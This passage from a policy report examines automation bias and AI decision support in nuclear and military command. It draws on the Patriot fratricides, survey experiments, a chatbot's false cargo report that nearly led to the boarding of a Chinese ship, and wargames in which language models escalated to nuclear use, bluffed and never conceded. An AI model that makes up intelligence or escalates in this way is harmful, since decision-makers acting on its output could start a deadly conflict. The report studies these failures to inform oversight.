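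The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was most likely in the loop. The British inquiry, which is the better evidence about this battery, says that the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. Hawley's account, however, implies that the Army was already using automatic mode widely, in which case the crew could only have vetoed the shot.

In the F/A-18 accident, people were in the loop while the launchers were on standby, because nothing could fire without a human order. Once a launcher was ready, they were on the loop. They could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

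In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to labels such as "human-in-the-loop" because some weapons can switch between human-authorized and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Patriot switched modes when one person gave a single order, apparently without realizing what it would do.

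In both accidents, the people in charge acted on a machine's mistake, and nobody would have died if they had done nothing. The usual worry about supervision is that a person will fail to stop a machine's mistake by staying silent. Requiring approval therefore protects much better against an operator who is absent or frozen than against one who believes what the screen shows. It also does little good if the person giving approval doesn't know they are giving it.

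### Why a good record can mislead

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. It thought a largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a campaign with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

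Patriot's record can look very safe or quite dangerous, depending on whether its mistakes are counted per flight or per engagement. It shot down two of about 41,000 flights, or one in 20,000. But by Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is 18 percent. On an ordinary day, a crew experiences something close to the first rate, because the system keeps correctly ignoring friendly planes. When the system identifies a target, the second rate is the relevant one, but a crew that has seen few or no engagements cannot learn it from experience.

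Distrusting Patriot would also have been risky, because a crew that habitually held its fire might have let a ballistic missile through. The board judged that eight of the system's nine engagements with ballistic missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had.

Nobody in the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was disciplined. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and that the crew had followed its procedures. Central Command also decided against punishing anyone for shooting down the F/A-18, despite the Army board's recommendation. These decisions seem fair to the people involved, but they also mean that a later crew could expect little trouble for following the system, while a crew that wrongly ignored an incoming missile might not survive.

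The inquiries led to changes on both sides. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. Britain began to carry out its inquiry's recommendations and others that the head of RAF Strike Command added after reviewing the inquiry. The additions included a check of each aircraft's identification signal after takeoff and a Tornado cockpit warning for every way the identification equipment could fail. Horowitz and colleagues say that Patriot operators now train on scenarios like these so that they don't trust the automation too much.

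### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a survey experiment to study how often people defer to a machine and who is most likely to do so. Two accidents are too few to show either. The experiment included about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented the whole adult population except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

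The task resembled a Patriot crew's. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds, in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden.

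After most answers, respondents received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser either as having had extensive testing and training or as still going through it, and they randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In the control rounds, respondents got no advice and could not switch.

Respondents switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, most often when the advice came from a fully trained human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human, perhaps because they expected software to make fewer mistakes than an analyst at that stage. The effects were small. Describing the AI as fully trained raised the switching rate by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points.

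The 23 percent figure probably understates how much the advice influenced people. If the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted respondents about half the time. Hardly anyone would have changed an answer the adviser had just confirmed, so respondents may have switched in nearly half of the cases where the adviser disagreed. They also switched for human advisers, which suggests that much of the effect comes from a readiness to take advice from anyone rather than a special trust in machines.

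Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people knew more about the technology. The table shows the estimated chance that a respondent switched after receiving the AI's advice.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read or heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or of using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
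| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their theory, complete novices avoid AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background rely on it about as much as they should.

The first two parts of the theory fit the table, but the third needs more evidence. On the combined measure, the most knowledgeable people switched less than the novices, so they might simply have distrusted the AI more. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions.

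A better sign of good judgment comes from respondents who had done badly in practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases in which these people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or from right to wrong, on the AI's advice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches were corrections, as one would expect from following random advice blindly. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were.

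Respondents' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right switched answers 18 percent of the time when the AI advised them, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Most people had little reason for confidence, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 and guessing would give 2.5.

### A virtual president under attack

Leaders have a lot to absorb at once during a nuclear alarm, and researchers can hardly test that on real presidents, so Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation that casts the participant as US president during a reported missile attack. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped develop the simulation, says they ran sessions with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021. According to *15 Minutes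 to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works, the simulated president has 15 minutes to respond, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even after a warning that the alarm might be false. Weiner says that people in such a crisis fall back on learned language and habits, and protect military assets more than human lives. In a seminar summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and doubt that any president would respond as rationally as US policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

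The virtual president was in the loop, since nothing launched without a decision. The published descriptions mention no AI adviser, so the study does not test automation bias, but it is relevant to how much protection an approval step gives. Barrett and colleagues assumed in their model that a leader who received a convincing false alarm in a crisis would launch half the time on average. In the study, two-thirds of participants launched. But they knew that nobody would die, and some may have been curious to see what a launch looked like. A real president would probably be more reluctant.

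Weiner has also tested whether people forget that they can refuse. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which more people declined to launch when the list of options included not launching. Some of the people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths chose no strike. A president can always reject every option, but apparently this doesn't occur to everyone under pressure. A supervisor may likewise overlook the option to cancel if the screen displays the threat in large red letters and the cancel command in a menu.

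### Too little trust, and what training can do

People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human after a mistake. Schneider and MacDonald surveyed controllers who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, because they thought a pilot with “skin in the game” would perform better. Other military personnel dispute this and say that troops are learning to trust drones.

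The same person can show both tendencies. According to Horowitz and colleagues, people are slow to believe a machine, but once convinced that it works, they become willing to give up their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which should make a nuclear officer less likely to follow one blindly.

Distrusting automation can also be dangerous. A supervisor who cancels every automated action may block a response to a real attack. A more immediate danger is that officers who distrust the software might keep an alert going after it correctly identifies an alarm as false, as American officers did in June 1980 despite NORAD's reassurance.

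Training can move people toward the right amount of trust. The RAF board thought the Patriot crew's training had contributed to the Tornado's loss, so better training might have helped prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that training helps, but they compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, and people who have studied AI may be better at judging advice for other reasons.

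Training is a limited cure for boredom, because knowing that attention fades after half an hour doesn't stop it from fading. The more promising remedy in Endsley and Kiris's work is to leave the person an active part of the task. This is a reason to have analysts assess at least some warnings themselves before they see the machine's answer, though doing so would use up some of the minutes that the software saved. Bainbridge also foresaw that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so little from daily work.

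### What carries over to nuclear crews

The mechanisms probably apply to nuclear warning better than the numbers do. Warning officers also spend long shifts waiting for an event that may never come, and they would also have minutes at most to respond in an emergency. They must follow strict procedures when a display shows an attack. These conditions would make it harder for anyone to overrule a machine.

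Other conditions favor the nuclear crews. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had one minute to decide, believed a missile was heading for its own position, and could see little of what other units saw. American warning officers have several kinds of sensor and work with people at other command posts, and the president would still have to approve a launch. More people help only if they check the evidence separately. In the F/A-18 accident, each post that reported a missile made the others surer of the same mistake.

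Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the military in their study, because junior personnel identify aircraft and neither group has decades of experience with AI. This is a fair argument when the question is whether advice changes people's minds, but it is less convincing when the question is how much. A warning officer has months or years of training, a career to protect and knowledge of how the sensors fail, while most of the respondents did barely better than chance. Horowitz and Kahn want future research to study people who work in national security.

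Officers in a nuclear warning center might even make the opposite error and trust the machine too little. Patriot crews worked with a system that had destroyed real missiles, but every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. Officers who often see false alarms get regular practice at dismissing them and may become too ready to do so. If better software cut false alarms from several a month to one in ten years, most officers would never see one while in the post. An alarm would then deserve more trust than it does now, but it could still easily be false, and the officer on duty would have no experience of correctly doubting one.

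## How AI can mislead a human who still makes the decision

A president who personally approves every launch is in the loop by any definition, but the decision may still rest on assessments that software produced minutes or months earlier. Such software, called decision support, sorts information, assesses threats or recommends options to the human who decides. It doesn't launch weapons, so a pledge that covers only the final decision doesn't restrict its use.

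### What software settles before the president chooses

In a hypothetical case, a satellite detects 40 flashes over an adversary's territory in an hour. A filter discards 37 of them as sunlight, fires or faults. Another program compares the remaining three with past missile launches and gives the event a threat score of 85 out of 100. A language model combines the score with intelligence reports and writes a paragraph describing a probable limited attack. Planning software then ranks four responses and puts a strike on the launch site first.

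The president reads the paragraph and picks a response. The president still has full authority, but doesn't know what the filter removed or which intelligence reports the summary omitted. The score might mean an 85 percent chance of attack, or only that the flashes closely resemble an old launch. The list of options may also be incomplete. In Weiner's survey experiment, more people declined to launch when the list included not launching, so a program that omitted that option could change the decision without anyone noticing.

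Human staff also make mistakes when they filter and summarize information, but a president can ask them why they reached a conclusion. If the conclusion came from software, the aide in the room may not be able to explain it.

Small error rates also add up along such a chain. If each of the four steps is right 95 percent of the time, the whole chain is right only 81 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent and no later step catches an earlier mistake. A leader told that every program was 95 percent accurate would probably expect the chain to be right more often than that.

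American commanders already use a chain like this in conventional war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also ranks targets and proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapons. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now need one. Using one system is faster, but commanders can no longer notice when separate systems disagree. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, and officers were supposed to review each one.

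### AI that leaders don't know about

Maven and the chatbots that staff officers use to draft papers are not officially part of the nuclear command system. Shanahan thinks such systems pose the less understood danger. Computer vision built for conventional targeting, or a language model that helps define a military problem, can combine with other inputs and eventually influence a nuclear decision.

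An AI program might mislabel several trucks at an adversary's base as missile launchers. An analyst includes the label in an assessment of the adversary's readiness, and planners use that assessment to prepare nuclear options. Nothing in the assessment shows that the label came from a program. A safety review of the nuclear command system would not find the error either, because the program is not part of that system.

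Shanahan therefore wants governments to trace how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, rank the possible effects from the most likely to the most dangerous, and show the results to senior civilian and military leaders. He wants this done in peacetime because a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. It would be a very large job because so many conventional systems feed into the nuclear ones.

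In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. That is hard to reconcile with the Washington workshop earlier that year, whose participants understood that the American system already included AI. He may not have counted older, rule-based software. His argument about indirect influence holds either way.

### Can AI count as one of the two sensors?

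The best-known American protection against a misleading warning is to confirm an attack with both infrared satellites and radar. This works because the two measure different things, so the same thing is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

An AI program that analyzes a satellite's data and reports a probable attack should not count as a second sensor. It takes no measurements of its own, so its report is an interpretation of the satellite's data, and the officers still have only one kind of evidence.

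Counting it anyway could be a serious mistake. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Let *r* be how many times more likely a piece of evidence is during a real attack than otherwise. For two independent pieces of evidence,

odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 before the satellite alarm, and the alarm's *r* is 100. The alarm raises the chance to about 1 percent. If the AI's report adds no new information, its *r* is 1 and the chance stays at 1 percent. An officer who treated the report as a second alarm of equal strength would put the chance at 50 percent.

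Confirmation is harder to define when AI processes the data from both sensors. The satellite and the radar still measure different things, but if the same model interprets both, one flaw in the model could produce two false readings that agree. If software also merges the readings into one score, officers cannot tell from a score of 85 whether the radar detected anything. They could avoid both problems by using separate software for each sensor and displaying the two results separately.

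AI could also find a new kind of evidence, for instance in photographs of missile bases. The photographs would then be the additional source, and an analyst could look at them. But they would usually show preparations rather than missiles in flight.

### A chatbot and a Chinese cargo ship

The two-sensor practice covers missile attacks, but not the many other intelligence reports that can bring nuclear-armed states into conflict. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, one such report circulated in the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode in September.

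*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship based on the report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped the operation.

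This whole account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. In the CNN text quoted by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. The most dramatic claims, that the intelligence report was “entirely false” and “almost started a war”, came from one person.

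The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The central story is plausible because four people gave consistent accounts, but nobody outside the government can check the details.

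The officials went back to the underlying intelligence shortly before the operation, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how they discovered the error. The discovery would be reassuring if it came from a routine check before a risky operation, but not if somebody simply had doubts, which is also possible. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them.

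The Maritime Executive also says the chatbot made up its conclusion. It may have done so, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry in real data. A rule that every claim must cite its source would expose an invented cargo, but a misreading might go unnoticed until someone who knew about nuclear equipment read the entry.

The standard format probably helped the error spread, because it made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their information was. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. The mixture of public and classified data could also have looked like confirmation from two independent sources, although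 a single program had interpreted both.

Humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst chose to send the report, commanders chose to act on it, and nobody would have boarded the ship without an order. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst's conduct, but it fits the commanders less well because they apparently didn't know a machine had produced the claim, so they were trusting a colleague's report. Training them to be skeptical of AI would not have helped unless somebody had told them AI was involved.

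The danger in this case was escalation into an armed clash between two nuclear-armed states. No public account suggests that anybody considered using nuclear weapons or that the missile warning system played any part. Whether the operation would have led to war is a guess, since China might have answered a boarding with only a diplomatic protest.

Even so, a clash would have changed how officers on both sides interpreted later warnings. In the earlier illustration, the chance that a one-sensor alarm was real rose from 0.04 percent on a normal day to 27 percent in a severe crisis. A president who trusted an alarm more because of the crisis would be reasoning correctly, but might not know that a chatbot's mistake had started the crisis. Shanahan had warned about this indirect route a few months before.

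The officials who stopped the operation also had time to reread the intelligence, because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea. Officers who received a missile warning with the same kind of error would have only minutes to check it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong. Commanders may also ask language models what to do, and researchers have used simulated crises to study the models' answers.

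*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two early studies from 2024. In Rivera and colleagues' wargames between invented nations, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. In rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. In Lamparth and colleagues' simulated US–China crisis, which had no nuclear options, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated in simulations.

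In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

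| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three cases of all-out war was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. The other two were GPT-5.2's and came from the accident rule, although its own choices had already been extreme. In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

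GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. That is worrying because a missile attack always comes with a deadline. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The models' predictions matter as much to decision support as their moves, because leaders want advisers to tell them what an adversary will do. In games without deadlines, the predictions missed by an average of 85 to 149 points, on a scale where nuclear threats begin at 125 and the use of nuclear weapons at 450. Some predictions made under deadlines were badly wrong. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down just before being destroyed by it. In one of them, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that the bluffing hid preparations for a real strike, but still predicted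 only a threat. A leader who received that assessment would have been misled by its conclusion even though the text mentioned the danger.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was the decision-maker and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions. Each model answered every version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose either to threaten nuclear use or to carry it out in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

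Part of the gap between the studies arises because one counts nuclear use per turn and the other per game. If turns were independent, a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would grow to 28 percent over 16 turns, about the average length of a game in the tournament. That is still far below 64 to 86 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the contest itself, in which the opponent was also escalating and one side had to win. The studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini.

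The models' inconsistency may be the most troubling result for a leader who relies on advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek's model did so for 42 percent. An aide who disliked the first recommendation could keep asking until the model gave one the aide liked, and the leader would see only that answer. However, a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

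Changes in the question also affected the answers. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this gap bias, because it may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Differences between languages are harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

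These studies can't show what would happen in a real command post. Only models played in the tournament, and each model's percentages come from 14 appearances, with a game against itself counted as two. The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out steps such as asking for more information or consulting allies. A government would probably add its own instructions and data, which could make a model more or less cautious. Still, the results show that a model can sound reasonable without being restrained, and that a single answer isn't enough to judge it by.

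### When software catches a human mistake

The same programs could also protect a leader from bad information. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, according to Klare. American intelligence maps apparently still showed the site as part of a military base. AI's role is unclear, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A program that compared the maps with recent satellite images might have prevented it. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

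Shanahan accepts that AI could make a crisis more stable by improving early warning and tracking an adversary's forces more consistently. He also expects people to remain “highly fallible”, and Schneider's remark about bad intelligence officers also suggests that people make mistakes without AI. The ship case shows that an analyst with a chatbot can produce a false report, but not that such analysts do so more often than analysts without one. Comparing them would require a count of correct and incorrect reports from both groups, which the public accounts don't provide.

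Software is most useful as a check when its mistakes differ from a person's. Suppose an analyst overlooks one false report in ten and a program overlooks one in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in fifty. But if the program writes the report and the analyst approves it after a quick look, the error rate may be close to the program's own.

The order in which the analyst and the AI work therefore matters. The Special Operations analyst reportedly let the chatbot reach the conclusion and then had AI format it. It would have been safer for the analyst to identify the cargo first and then ask software to find evidence against that conclusion. This takes longer, so busy analysts may avoid it.

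### Extending “meaningful human control” to advice

Diplomats and lawyers developed the idea of "meaningful human control" mainly for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) proposes applying it to decision support as well. The paper argues that a human who formally decides, but has no real chance to examine the AI's advice, provides only a façade of control.

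Their first example is nuclear early warning. Supporters of AI hope that faster processing would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody must then spend time checking the program's answer. Testing might show that the program is right 99.9 percent of the time, but not whether it is right today. It may make errors that no person would make, and people may not be able to follow its reasoning. In Marsh's old timetable, the steps that software could speed up take about three minutes in total. If checking the result took four minutes, the president would have at least a minute less to think.

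This objection is strong against a program that replaces a human assessment but weaker against one that only helps people check warnings. Officers already spend time on these checks, and software that quickly brought up the right sensor data could shorten them.

The other example is Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, where the time pressure came from commanders rather than incoming missiles. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose sources were anonymous. One source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases. Staff also felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.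 If these accounts are accurate, staff could have rejected any target but had almost no chance to find a reason to do so.

Amoroso and colleagues propose a requirement with several parts. The people who decide must be in a position to judge whether the software has perceived the situation correctly, to form a considered opinion of its recommendations, to foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and to filter what it tells them. Three measures would support this:

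- Designers should present results in a form that people can interpret, build in delays before the gravest decisions, and flag moments when users are likely to rely on the software too much.
- Armed forces should specify who is responsible for what, from the design of a system to its use.
- Training should teach “reflective skepticism”, and not only which buttons to press.

In the ship case, the requirement would have exposed that the commanders could not judge whether the software had identified the cargo correctly, because they apparently couldn't tell from the report that software had identified it. Delaying the boarding would also have done little harm.

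The requirement is much harder to apply to a missile attack. A president with ten minutes cannot personally verify a satellite reading, and could not before AI existed. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the whole chain, so that somebody with the right skills and enough time has checked each machine judgment before the president relies on it. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, there may not be time even for that. A government that took the requirement seriously would then have to stop planning to launch on warning, which is a much larger change than redesigning a screen.

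Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but they admit that the politics are unfavorable, and Russia already opposes the phrase “meaningful human control” in international agreements. Their second choice is for states to write the requirement into their own doctrines and military manuals, which would be easier. A state could begin with the disclosure rule that Shanahan recommends, because people can't question a machine's judgment unless they know that a machine made it.

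## Proposals to make human control testable

A pledge to keep a human in the loop requires a person to act before a launch, but it doesn't limit the risk that the whole system, including the people in it, launches by mistake. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to limit that risk directly, for example to less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Others have proposed more practical measures, consistent with the call in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) for agreements that turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

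### A limit borrowed from nuclear reactors

Saltini and Pan took the idea from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. Early reactor rules required certain equipment, such as backup systems, but regulators did not explicitly consider how likely a given chain of failures was. A 1975 study introduced event trees, which start from a fault and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. The commission expanded its research into these methods after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1986 it set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

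This kind of rule specifies the required result but leaves the method open. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think the approach suits nuclear command because states will use AI in different ways and the technology keeps changing, so a list of required safeguards would soon be out of date.

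The reactor system's independent oversight would be hard to copy. The commission is separate from the companies that run the plants and can shut a plant down. No outside body has that power over a country's nuclear forces, so each government would be evaluating its own work.

### An event tree for one false report

In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI program generates false threat data. Backup systems may correct the error automatically, or human operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, somebody drafts strike recommendations from the false data. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the table uses assumed ones. It also adds a last step, in which leaders decide whether to act.

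| Step | Starting case | Analysts trust the machine | Leaders believe the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False threat reports per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Analysts miss it | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Leaders act on it | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Yearly risk of launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Compared with the limit | 100 times | 500 times | 5,000 times |

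The risk is the product of the four figures above it. In the starting case,

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 per year. People check the warning and people decide on the launch, so this system would satisfy most of the existing pledges, yet its risk is a hundred times the limit. The real gap would be wider, because the limit covers every kind of fault that could start the sequence and this tree covers only one.

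In the second case, the risk is five times higher because the analysts have come to trust the software. The rules are unchanged and no one has been removed from the chain, so the same promise of human control would apply in both cases.

The same arithmetic can favor more AI. If new software cut false reports from one a year to one every ten years, but analysts failed to catch half of them instead of a tenth, the risk would fall by half. That assumes leaders would stay as skeptical as before, which is doubtful if they hardly ever saw a false alarm.

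### When one fault defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one describes what happens after the earlier safeguards have failed. The analysts' 10 percent must therefore be their error rate on the false reports that got past the backup systems. Those reports are probably the most convincing, so a test on ordinary false reports would underestimate the analysts' error rate.

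A shared cause makes this much worse. Suppose that one false report in a thousand comes from corrupted data that both the backup systems and the analysts rely on. Both miss it. Everything the leaders see now agrees, so suppose they act on it 10 percent of the time. This path alone gives

1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times the risk of the entire starting case. Better analysts would not help, because the evidence they check is wrong too. The false alarm of 1979 was a fault of roughly this kind, although the sensors still gave correct readings.

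Reactor regulators have the same problem and have kept a rule called defense in depth, which requires layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail together. Saltini and Pan want nuclear command systems to follow it too. They add that early regulators relied on redundancy alone and got poor results, so engineers would need the event tree to find which layers share a weakness.

### Can anyone estimate one in ten million?

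Confirming by observation alone that the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear launch is within the limit of 1 in 10,000,000 would take about 30 million years without such a launch, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The eighty years without one so far rule out only a yearly risk above about 4 percent.

Analysts would have to build the figure from its parts, some of which they could measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests measuring how often a model invents facts, using realistic and possibly secret military data. It also suggests studying operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and attacking the system as an enemy might. If analysts missed 10 out of 100 false reports in drills, their true error rate would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. That is precise enough to be useful, though people may behave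 differently when they suspect a drill.

The leaders' step is the hardest to estimate because no drill can show how a president would react to an apparently real attack. The table's first and last columns differ only in that guess, and the 50 percent in the last column is the average that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a crisis. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. A complete tree would be far larger, since the American system has more than 200 components according to the federation's memo. Shanahan thinks exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient, and would apply the precautionary principle to AI in nuclear operations.

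Two countries that each just met the limit would have a combined yearly risk of 1 in 5 million. Barrett and colleagues estimate a 2 percent yearly chance of an American or Russian launch on a false alarm, and even the low end of their range is a thousand times higher than 1 in 5 million. Either those estimates are much too high, or the command systems of 2013 already fell far short of the test, even without modern AI.

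Saltini and Pan admit that such methods handle human and organizational failures poorly, and that states may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promising human control is not enough. This is a persuasive reason to build event trees, but a weaker one to set a numerical limit. A government that announced a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 based on guesses about its own leader would be offering the same “illusion of safety” that Saltini and Pan object to in the pledges.

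Comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates. In the table, the fivefold rise in the second column would be the same if false reports came ten times as often. Governments could therefore test Saltini and Pan's more general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, without agreeing on the absolute level of risk. They would also need to keep the rule that a person approves every launch, because a limit on risk alone would allow a fully automatic launch system if its owner calculated a low enough number. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on their commitment to human control.

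### Who could check the other proposals

A government can test its own command system in ways it would never allow a rival to. The table separates these internal tests from the checks a rival could make.

| Proposal | What it would change | How a state could test itself | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Independent reviewers look for routes to a mistaken launch | See whether commanders fixed the faults | That a review took place |
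| Bans by function | People do the named task without AI | Trace the connections and inspect the software | Little for software, more for a type of craft |
| Disclosure of AI in advice | Leaders know which claims came from a program | Trace sample reports back to their sources | Almost nothing |
| Inaction as the default | Silence stops the action | Stage an alarm with nobody at the console | Almost nothing |
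| A non-AI warning channel | Officers can compare the AI's assessment with plain sensor data | Switch off the AI during an exercise | Little |
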